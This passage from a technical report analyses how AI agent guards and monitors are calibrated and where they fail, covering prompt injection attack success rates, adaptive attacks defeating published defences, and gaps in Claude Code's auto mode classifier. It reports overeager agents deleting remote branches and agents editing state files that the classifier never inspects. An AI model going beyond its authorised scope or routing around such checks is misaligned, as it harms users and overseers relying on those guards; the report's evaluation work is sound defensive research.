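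The false alarms were also unevenly spread. At the stricter threshold for a 5% budget, the text monitor raised only two, an overall rate of 2.7%. Both were among the 14 safe cases set in Slack, a workplace chat service, so the rate there was 14.3%. By the share formula, a company that used the agent only in Slack should expect the higher rate, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 43%.

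Gao's results were less extreme on two data sets of single requests, where activation monitors with a 10% budget raised false alarms on 2.0% of safe requests in one and 6.4% of new safe requests in the other. The fourth data set, ST-WebAgentBench, had only 23 usable calibration units, too few for Gao to set a threshold and measure whether it transferred.

A guard that needs less computation did worse. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a guard against instructions that spread from one AI agent to another through email. It uses three standard measures of shared wording to compare an agent's reply with the old emails the agent has read, and raises an alert if the reply is too similar. Xiao calibrated it on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and chose a threshold that would allow at most three alerts. It produced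 none for either model.

Xiao then froze the calibrated thresholds and tested them on 192 new legitimate replies per model, with new request templates and new formats for the old emails. The guard wrongly flagged 15 of Luna's replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%). In separate tests with planted instructions, 19 of Luna's outputs made two later agents in a row carry out the instruction. The guard caught 11 of those outputs at its default threshold but only one at the calibrated threshold.

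Reweighting could not have prevented this, because the calibration and test sets had the same mix: a quarter each of acknowledgements, quotations, paraphrases and reused templates. The entire change occurred within those types. Xiao changed the templates and formats together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. In an earlier version, where calibration and test replies shared templates, the calibrated guard raised no false alerts on the test.

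Part of Luna's result may come from the small number of calibration templates rather than from drift. The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 templates. If all the replies to a template behave alike, zero alerts in 24 templates are compatible with a true alert rate of up to 11.7%, which is above Luna's 7.8%. Sol's 35.9% is too far above that limit to be explained this way.

The share of replies that such a guard flags still depends heavily on the mix of reply types. At the default threshold, the guard flagged none of Sol's acknowledgements, 4% of its paraphrases, and all of its quotations and reused templates, or 51% overall. In a mailbox where 95% of replies were acknowledgements and the rest were quotations, it would flag 5% at the same threshold.

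### Separate thresholds by the role of a field

Rahman and colleagues tested a guard designed to treat the fields of an agent's tool call differently according to their role. A payment call, for example, has a recipient, an amount and a message. Text from an untrusted email may reasonably influence the message but should never determine the recipient. The guard scores each field by how much more it resembles untrusted text than it resembles the user's request. It then applies a separate threshold, calibrated by conformal risk control, to each role, such as target, command, credential or content.

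A single overall limit failed as the α/w formula predicts. Target fields, which determine where an action goes, made up about 12% of all fields. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, a guard with a 10% overall limit let violations through in only 2.9% of all fields, but these included every attacked target field.

For the transfer test, Rahman and colleagues froze the thresholds and applied them to eight new conditions with a different attack or agent model. The limit was 2% of target fields. They compared their guard with simplified versions of two published defences, PACT and FIDES, over 20 random splits of the data. They also measured the guard's downsides on AgentDojo, where a guard can either reject a flagged call or replace the flagged value with a trusted one.

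| Guard | Shifted conditions within the limit | Acceptable fields blocked or changed | Tasks completed, rejecting flagged calls | Tasks completed, replacing flagged values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 0% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| PACT-style | 61% | 6.6% | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| FIDES-style | 48% | 30.4% | 22.2% | 27.5% |
| Thresholds by role | 100% | 30.6% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

The guard with thresholds by role stayed within the limit in all eight tests, but it interfered with nearly a third of acceptable fields, more than four times as many as the PACT-style guard. If it rejected the calls it flagged, the agent completed fewer than a third as many tasks as with no guard. Some of its robustness must come from strictness, since a guard that blocked everything would also pass every test. But strictness can't explain all of it, because the FIDES-style guard interfered just as often and passed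 fewer than half of the tests.

The conformal correction contributed nothing to the frozen result, since fixed thresholds by role also passed in every condition without it. When Rahman and colleagues recalibrated on data from the new conditions, the correction raised the pass rate from 89.4% to 97.5%. It also seems to have helped in a harder test, where they calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tools and tested on the fourth. The frozen conformal thresholds by role passed in all 24 combinations of model and tool group, compared with 19 for fixed thresholds by role and 14 for the PACT-style guard.

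These results don't contradict Gao's, even though both studies used AgentDojo, because one study limited false alarms and the other limited missed violations. If all scores rise on new data, a frozen threshold produces more false alarms than the limit allows but misses fewer violations. A developer who has tested whether one rate holds on new data therefore knows little about whether the other does.

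Rahman and colleagues replayed recorded runs, so the agents could not replan after a block, and the true number of tasks lost to blocking could be higher or lower. In the recordings, between 85% and 94% of target fields were under attack, depending on the model, which is far more than in normal use. As with DreamGuard's missed cases, the violation rate would be much lower if attacks were rare, even if the guard stopped the same share of them.

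Rare roles were difficult to calibrate. Passwords and other credentials appeared in so few calls that the calibration sets held between 0 and 22 of them. Rahman and colleagues had to pool credentials with targets and commands, so the certificate covered only the average of the pool, and the violation rate for credentials could still be high.

### Earlier tasks in the same session

Most agent safety benchmarks present each dangerous task in a fresh session, while real users often give an agent one task after another. To measure the difference, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, had seven open-weight models complete up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking an account balance, and then respond to a harmful user request, such as one involving fraud. They used 400 harmful requests in 16 simulated environments, and a language model judged whether the agent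 had acted, or meant to act, harmfully.

| Model | Handled safely as the first task | After 1 ordinary task | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
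| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% |

Every model became safer as the session went on, by 9 to 52 percentage points. For requests like these, a benchmark of fresh sessions underestimates how safe agents are later in a session. It can also rank them wrongly. Qwen3-4B starts 9 points behind Qwen3.5-9B and ends 5 points ahead, and Qwen3-30B-A3B also overtakes Gemma 4 E4B.

An agent could become safer by doing less. Sun and colleagues found signs of this when they kept the ordinary requests but replaced the agent's work with a stock reply such as "Sure, I can help." After 20 of these tasks, Llama-3.3-70B handled 86% of harmful requests safely, compared with 62% after real work. But the models had learned from the stock replies to answer without using tools, and their scores on API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tool use, fell by 2 to 28 points. After real work, scores on two such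 benchmarks changed by −4 to +8 points, so inactivity does not explain the main result.

The improvement was smaller elsewhere, averaging 23 points on AgentHarm, which consists of explicitly harmful requests, and 8 points on Agent-SafetyBench, where the danger is less obvious and the judge stricter. Sun and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary tasks activate a more cautious "agent persona".

They recommend having the agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before deployment and keeping these in its history. The history would then be part of the configuration, so the developer would have to include it in the benchmark runs. The earlier tasks would also protect against users who open a new session to make a harmful request. The experiments did not cover accidents on legitimate tasks, or sessions with more than 20 earlier tasks.

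Making a single task longer can have the opposite effect, as it did when Jia and colleagues allowed ten turns instead of four. A long session could therefore make each harmful request less likely to succeed while long tasks make accidents more likely, so a developer has to measure both.

Long sessions also cause problems for guards that keep a history of earlier steps. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that schedule machine maintenance. The monitor compares each estimate of a machine's remaining life with estimates it accepted earlier. A false alarm leaves its history outdated, which can lead to more false alarms. When calibrated on separate stretches of sensor data with a target of 5%, it escalated 14% of normal stretches on one test set.

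Calibrating on each machine's whole history solved the problem. The monitor then escalated 2.7% of normal stretches across all the test sets. The same approach should suit a guard like DreamGuard, which adds up risk over an agent's steps, with each whole session as the independent unit. A 5% target requires at least 19 calibration sessions that resemble real ones in length and content. The guarantee holds only on average across sessions, so a few users could still have many false alarms.

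### Harder tasks and unclear requests

Longer tasks might hide a harmful step among harmless ones, or give the agent more information to help recognise it. To test this, *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 375 harmful tasks written at three levels of complexity, defined by the number of tool calls needed, and three levels of concealment. The researchers added 60 harmless tasks and ran eight models on all 435 in a simulation.

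Task complexity had no consistent effect. Several models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, refused the most complex harmful tasks more often than the simplest ones. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a lack of ability, since agents that could not plan a task ended up refusing it. If they are right, some of the safety a benchmark records on complex tasks will disappear when the developer switches to a more capable model. A developer can check for this by counting failed attempts separately from refusals.

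Having to choose tools had a clearer effect. In one version, the agent picked from 53 tools, as it would in real use. In the other, it received the right tool for each step and only had to fill in the details.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, agent picks tools | Harmful tasks refused, tools supplied | Harmless tasks refused, agent picks tools | Harmless tasks refused, tools supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
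| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 91.5% | 8.3% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76.0% | 95.2% | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 78.1% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.2% | 70.1% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74.4% | 93.9% | 0% | 0% |

A benchmark that supplies the tools would greatly overstate how often these agents refuse harmful tasks in deployment. Ma and colleagues think planning competes with safety for the model's attention. They asked the models beforehand whether each harmful task might cause harm, and the models answered yes more than 99% of the time, so the agents often went ahead with tasks they could recognise as dangerous. Supplying the tools may also make the harmful plan more obvious, which would produce the same gap in refusal rates.

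The last two columns show that the change affects models differently. GPT-5-Mini refused more harmful and harmless tasks when it received the tools, including 21 of the 60 harmless ones, so it mostly moved to a more cautious point on its frontier. Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused many more harmful tasks and still no harmless ones, so the frontier itself moved. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the change.

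Unclear instructions reduced safety more reliably than complexity did. At nearly every level of complexity, the models refused fewer harmful tasks as Ma and colleagues hid the purpose better, for example by presenting the purchase of bomb-making materials as agricultural research. Instructions can also be unclear by accident, as when an honest user forgets to say which account to pay from. The agent should then ask a question instead of refusing. The results give little evidence of how often agents ask in such cases, or how often they guess, as coding agents sometimes do when an instruction doesn't specify what they may change.

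Different users can also give identical instructions and need different responses. One company may let its agent share a contact's phone number, while another forbids it. Xiao built 64 pairs of cases in which the request, the retrieved contact and the proposed reply were identical, and only the policy differed. Any guard that is given only this text must treat both cases in a pair alike, so it gets exactly one right and scores 64 out of 128. A guard that used the policy got all 128 right.

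If one customer permits a task and another forbids it, a guard that doesn't have their rules gives the task the same score in both cases, so no threshold can separate them. This problem doesn't appear on a benchmark where every user has the same policy. A developer whose customers have different rules therefore has to give the guard those rules as an input and include such tasks in the calibration set.

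### Sampling settings

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Many benchmarks use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word, while deployed agents usually choose partly at random. The evidence on whether this difference affects safety appears to conflict.

Ma and colleagues ran every model with greedy decoding and again at temperature 0.6, which adds a moderate amount of randomness. For seven of the eight models, the share of harmful tasks refused changed by less than 2.5 points in both versions of the test. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that share rose at temperature 0.6, by 4.3 points when the model picked the tools and 9.3 points when it received them.

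Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, argue that runs with greedy decoding miss rare but dangerous behaviour. Their system, BOA, starts from a model's sampling settings and searches the tree of possible responses and tool results for unsafe paths, ignoring paths that are too improbable. They applied it to 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench with four Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. BOA found unsafe paths even on prompts where all four models were safe under greedy decoding. Llama-3.1-70B had the best safety score on these prompts, 0.88 out of 1.

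That score does not mean the agent would misbehave 12% of the time, because BOA deliberately searches for unsafe branches. The paper defines the score by the probability of each path, but it describes the experimental figure as the fraction of explored paths that were safe. Checking an agent against a safety limit requires an estimate of how often it misbehaves, and the search only shows what it could do.

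The two findings can both be true, because an average can stay the same while individual tasks become unpredictable. Suppose an agent with greedy decoding is always safe on one task and always unsafe on another. With random sampling, it might be unsafe 10% of the time on the first and 90% on the second. Its average violation rate over the two tasks is 50% either way. But a user who runs the first task every day for a month has a 96% chance of at least one violation with random sampling, compared with zero under greedy decoding.

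A developer can avoid this source of drift by running the benchmark with the deployed agent's sampling settings. Repeating each task several times then gives a violation rate for that task instead of a single pass or fail, although the repeats still count as one independent unit. For tasks that users will run daily, such as a scheduled backup, the rate per task matters more than the benchmark average.

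## How attackers move the frontier

Attackers choose their inputs in response to the guard, whereas ordinary users' tasks change for reasons unrelated to it. With prompt injection, attackers can plant instructions in a web page or an email, see whether the agent obeys, try again, and concentrate on the cases where it is weakest. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, therefore depends on the attacker as well as the configuration. No fixed sample of attacks can represent future attacks the way a sample of refund requests can represent next month's requests.

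In an invented example, a developer tests two guards on 1,000 planted instructions, 100 from each of ten types. Guard G stops every attack of nine types but lets through 20 of the 100 attacks of the tenth. Guard H lets through 3 of the 100 attacks of each type. The attack success rate is 2% for G and 3% for H, so if the agent completes equally many tasks with either guard, G dominates H. But an attacker who finds G's weak spot will use only the tenth type. Those attacks succeed 20% of the time against G and still only 3% of the time against H, so H is then the better guard.

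In the formula V = Σ w_k · v_k, the attacker shifts weight to the types with the largest v_k. Reweighting the benchmark in advance cannot correct for this, because the weights depend on which guard the developer chooses. The attacker may also invent a type that is not among the benchmark's ten.

As with DreamGuard's missed cases, the overall violation rate can stay far below a 5% limit if attacks are rare. That low rate can understate the risk, because attackers have a reason to spread an attack that works, and a successful attack can do much more damage than a typical accident.

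### Repeated attempts

As with false alarms over the actions of a task, if each of k attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. Anthropic, which tested its browser agent against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment, has said that a 1% attack success rate is still a meaningful risk. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts at or below 5%, p must be at most 0.051%. Showing with 95% confidence that p is that low would take about 5,800 independent attempts with no successes.

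Published results show how well the formula works. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on the model's safety tests, gives attack success rates after different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reported similar figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The results below are for models without additional safeguards.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success, by the formula | At least one success, measured |
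|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, attacks from a red-teaming competition | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% (1 of 14 scenarios) |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula's figure is too high in every row, probably because it assumes all scenarios are equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that half the scenarios have p = 2% and the other half can't be broken. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts now break 43% of scenarios instead of 63%, and no number of attempts breaks more than half.

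Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in coding and in the graphical interface, but the risk was distributed very differently across scenarios. In the graphical interface, all the successes (about 15 in 2,800 attempts) occurred in one scenario, where 7.5% of attempts succeeded. An attacker who found that scenario would have a better than even chance of success within ten attempts. The average of 0.54% is far below the rate in that scenario and above the rate in the other 13, where no attempt succeeded.

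Whether a safeguard seems to help can depend on whether successes are counted by attempt or by scenario. When Anthropic added probes that inspect tool results to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Chance could explain both changes. A developer who sets a limit on successful attacks should say whether it applies to attempts or to scenarios, and how many attempts it assumes.

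The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it assumes the attacker learns nothing between attempts. If later attempts are better than earlier ones, p rises and the risk grows faster than the formula predicts.

Anthropic argues that real attackers are in a weaker position than those in its adaptive tests, because they usually don't know the target deployment and so can't optimise against it, and because repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. This argument is good when one attacker targets one company. It is weaker when an attacker plants instructions in a page that many agents read, because the attacker then gets many attempts without repeating any on the same user. If 1,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, the expected number of victims is two, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of a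 product that anyone can buy, although they still wouldn't know the victim's files and settings.

### Fixed and adaptive attack sets

The attacks in a fixed set are written without seeing how the tested defence responds to them. An adaptive attacker observes the response and revises the attack, which can raise the success rate substantially. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, beat 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, mostly with success rates above 90%, although the majority of these defences had rates near zero in their original evaluations.

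Later studies found smaller gaps, but in the same direction. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success rates on AgentDojo's built-in attacks had rates of up to 50% under adaptive attacks. The adaptive attacks were run on only 40 cases per model, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the 50% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

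Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They note that by mid-2025 fixed attack sets were no longer difficult for the best models, and that some recent models also resist more than 99% of the attacks people wrote for a public competition. But the strongest versions of their adaptive attacker still succeeded against even the most resistant models they tested. A developer who relied on the fixed sets or the competition attacks could have reported an attack success rate near zero for some of those models.

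The attacker's goal was always an unrelated tool call, usually a harmless one, so these successes do not measure harm. If a model obeys such an instruction but would refuse a dangerous one, it still counts as a successful attack. The researchers also switched off the protections that surround the Gemini models in products. The most important result for an operating point is that every model became less resistant when the attacker used a more capable model. A configuration within its limit today can therefore exceed it next year even if the agent, the guard and the users' tasks stay the same.

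A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of safety, because the attacker may have been poor. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence, tried an automated adaptive attack on the defended models. For most configurations, the attack never got the first partial success it needed to improve. The paper doesn't count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. The only adaptive attacker whose code Kurakin and colleagues could obtain also rarely succeeded, even against older models, so a developer who had tested with it alone could have reported excellent results.

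### No successes in 720 attempts

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs compared two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per configuration. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

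Claude Code ran in auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Codex ran both in Auto-review, its counterpart to auto mode, and without a guard.

| Agent and model | Guard | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | auto mode | 0 of 720 | 0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | auto mode | 0 of 720 | 0% |
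| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | auto mode | 0 of 720 | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

With zero successes in 720 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/720), or 0.4% per attempt, if all attempts were independent. But ten runs of one scenario resemble each other. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or 4.1%, and it applies to the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed. That would be just enough to certify a limit of 5%, but far from enough for 1%. Testing three models doesn't lower the bound, because all of them faced the same 72 scenarios.

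Both bounds apply only to attacks from the same source as those in the test. Another kind of attack could work every time without changing the 720 results.

The attacks were also not adapted to the systems being tested. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then applied them to newer models behind guards that the optimisation had not targeted. It is unclear which company this favours. Attacks that work on one Claude model may transfer better to another Claude model than to GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic may have fixed the weaknesses of Opus 4.7 in its successors.

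Both agents used a browser integration that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic says the results therefore measure the underlying model more than a complete deployment. The comparison also covers only particular versions, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

The zero success rate is surprisingly weak evidence of how well auto mode itself works. Without auto mode or any other additional safeguard, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had only two attacks left to stop. Auto-review had far more attacks left to stop, and it cut the successes against GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%. The test is good evidence that the Claude models resisted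 these attacks better, but it can't be used to calibrate a safeguard when the model resists almost all the attacks without one.

Even the comparison between companies, 42 successes against 0, is less certain than it looks. With ten runs per scenario, the 42 successes came from between 5 and 42 scenarios. If they came from only 5, an exact paired test by scenario would give p = 0.06.

Simon Willison, a software developer, welcomed the results but asked for more independent confirmation. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. Within weeks, an outside researcher reported hijacking Claude Code in up to 80% of attempts (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*). Anthropic replied that the software was working as designed, so part of the dispute seems to be about what counts as a violation.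 The attacks were different, so the 80% does not contradict the zero, but it shows that a bound from one set of attacks is weak evidence about another.

### A retest on attacks the developer had not seen

Developers can also split attacks into development and calibration data. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, did this in a two-week pilot with auto mode. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier blocked them. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set of attacks, which Anthropic never received.

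According to Anthropic, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks in the second set that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If Anthropic had only patched the classifier against the attacks it received, the classifier would not have improved on the second set.

The second set alone probably improved a little less. Starting from a miss rate of 12%, catching half of the misses and losing 2% of the catches would give

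0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% = 7.8%

The published 7% also includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, and the classifier should do better on those than on unseen ones. By the same calculation, the change would make results worse overall if attackers mostly used attacks that the old classifier handled well, so that it missed fewer than about 3.8%.

Anthropic gives no false-positive rates for the retest, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from a better frontier and how much from a stricter operating point on the old one. Extra information could well have improved the frontier, but Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) warns that giving a monitor too much information makes it slower and more expensive, and exposes it to prompt injection.

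Apollo describes the work as a pilot to develop its methods and reports no rates, so all the figures come from Anthropic. Anthropic says that the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that 7% is not an estimate for real traffic. The same testers produced both sets of attacks, so the second set shows that the improvement carries over to other attacks by Apollo, but not that it would hold against an attacker who studied the new classifier. The testers would have to attack the new classifier afresh to show that. Apollo plans to repeat such campaigns when developers release new monitors or when models become more dangerous.

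### What fixed sets can still show

Despite their weaknesses, fixed attack sets take few resources to run and are repeatable. If a new version of an agent fails attacks that the old one resisted, the developer can see exactly where it has regressed. A high attack success rate is also informative, unlike a low one, because a real attacker can do at least as well by copying the known attacks.

Fixed sets can also rank defences when the differences are large. On the competition attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.8, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna is unlikely to be safer than Opus 5 against most attackers. But the system card leaves Gemini 3.1 Pro out of direct comparison because it was included in the competition that produced the attacks, so participants had already tuned some of them to it.

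Smaller differences don't carry over reliably. Opus 5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on the competition attacks (2.0% versus 5.9%), but in the coding test, attackers broke 13 of 40 scenarios with Opus 5 and 7 with Sonnet 5. One model's results can also vary greatly by type of task. Opus 4.6 resisted all attacks across 200 attempts in a coding environment, but in a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

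Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A fixed set of attacks measures progress on specific cases. A developer can reasonably use one to reject weak configurations before running an adaptive test, but should not use the attack success rate from a fixed set to show that an operating point is within a safety limit.

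### Limits on what an agent can reach

These tests all estimate how often an attack succeeds. The alternative is to assume that one eventually will, and to restrict what the agent could then do. An agent with no access to customer records can't leak them, however persuasive the planted instruction is. Willison takes this view, and responded to the auto mode results by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that an attacker could use to cause harm.

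*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence for such limits. Its adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defended configurations in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary program code, which inspected each response before the user received it, was the only defence that held, letting no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

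The way the check works matters more than the count of 15,000. The usual bound doesn't apply to that count because adaptive attempts are not independent. But the check is program code, which doesn't follow instructions in the text it inspects and has no risk score for an attacker to push below a threshold. This is still a single study of one kind of harm. A filter for secrets wouldn't stop an agent from deleting files, and developers can also make mistakes in code or permissions.

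Restricting access also reduces the number of tasks the agent completes, so these limits belong on the safety-success frontier too. In the office-assistant example, 25% of deployment tasks involve sending, paying or deleting. Removing the tools for these actions would make all of those tasks impossible. A narrower rule could block these tools only after the agent has read content from outside the company. If 30% of those tasks require such content, the rule affects 7.5% of all tasks.

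Whether giving up 7.5% of tasks is worth it depends on the harm prevented. A few misdirected meeting invitations would not justify that loss. The case is stronger for payments or stolen credentials, because the developer would otherwise have to show that attacks almost never succeed. That could take thousands of attempts for each version of the guard, and the testing would have to start again whenever attackers got a better model.

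## One operating point measured on different data: Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, the guard that Trajectory Labs and Apollo attacked, shows how much a guard's error rates can depend on the test data. Since March 2026, Anthropic and two outside research groups have tested it on routine work, real mistakes, synthetic attacks and ambiguous requests. The share of unsafe actions it missed ranged from 5.7% to 81%.

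### How auto mode decides

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file, and users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Users tired of approving requests could set up an isolated environment, which takes work to maintain, or switch off all permission checks. In auto mode, a guard decides whether to approve actions instead. Anthropic tuned the guard mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager agents, which understand the task but go further than the user wants. In one internal incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a remote server.

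An action can take one of three routes:

- Tools that only read or search files run without a check, and so do commands that the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one allowing every Python command.
- File edits inside the project directory also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
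- Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. In March, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The classifier has two stages. The first is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers yes or no without reasoning. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding, so auto mode blocks an action only when both stages flag it. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the wording of that instruction controls much of what a numerical threshold controls in other guards.

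The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This keeps instructions planted in tool output from reaching the classifier and prevents the agent's explanations from influencing its decision, but it also removes useful evidence. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number from a list, the classifier can't check the number because it doesn't see the list.

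After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. The decision returns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a single false positive usually causes only a retry.

### The March figures

Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the two stages together.

| | Acceptable actions blocked, 10,000 internal tool calls | Unsafe actions missed, 52 real overeager actions | Unsafe actions missed, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
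|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release actions that the first has flagged but can't block any others, so adding it makes the guard looser. It released 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. That is a good trade-off for most coding work, but it nearly tripled the number of overeager actions that got through.

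The 0.4% applies to single calls, so if errors were independent, a session with 100 such calls would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. As a rough comparison from real sessions, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Gusto, a software company, found at least one block in about 10% of its session transcripts. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the classifier works and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks, but the 10% combines correct and incorrect blocks, so it can't show either.

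The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It is 9 misses in 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52 (3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%), so it is probably an average over repeated runs.

Anthropic also says it tuned the first stage on this same set of overeager actions and used the set to compare inputs for the classifier. The 6.6% is therefore probably too low. Some of that bias carries over to the 17%, since an action the first stage misses never reaches the second.

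Anthropic collected the 52 actions from cases where an employee refused the action at the time or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits unsafe actions that nobody noticed, and those may be harder for a classifier to detect too.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to fix this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

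### Requests that leave the scope unclear

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on this kind of judgement in April 2026. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests vary in how explicit they are, how many items they could cover, and whether they concern production systems.

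A fixed rule determines which items the user has authorised the agent to change. The other items often have nearly the same names. In one case, the agent may cancel job-dev-4812-a but must leave job-dev-4812-s alone.

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model judged each one against the rule. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

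| Actions | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Acceptable, blocked | Acceptable, allowed | Unsafe missed | Acceptable blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Edits inside the project (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| **All (253)** | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 95% interval for the 81.0% is 73.8% to 87.4%, with each request as the independent unit.

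The 51 missed edits never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project directory without classifying them. AmPermBench keeps the state of its simulated systems in such files, and when the agent could not find the command it expected, it often edited the file instead. A stricter classifier would not catch these edits.

How much this gap matters depends on the project, because an edit to a file that controls live infrastructure can do serious damage, while most edits to source code are easy to undo. The benchmark probably overstates the problem for ordinary coding, since 49 of the 51 missed edits occurred in one of its four task types, the deletion of stored files. But leaving out that task type barely lowers the classifier's miss rate. It still missed 35 of the 56 unsafe actions (62.5%) it checked in the other three.

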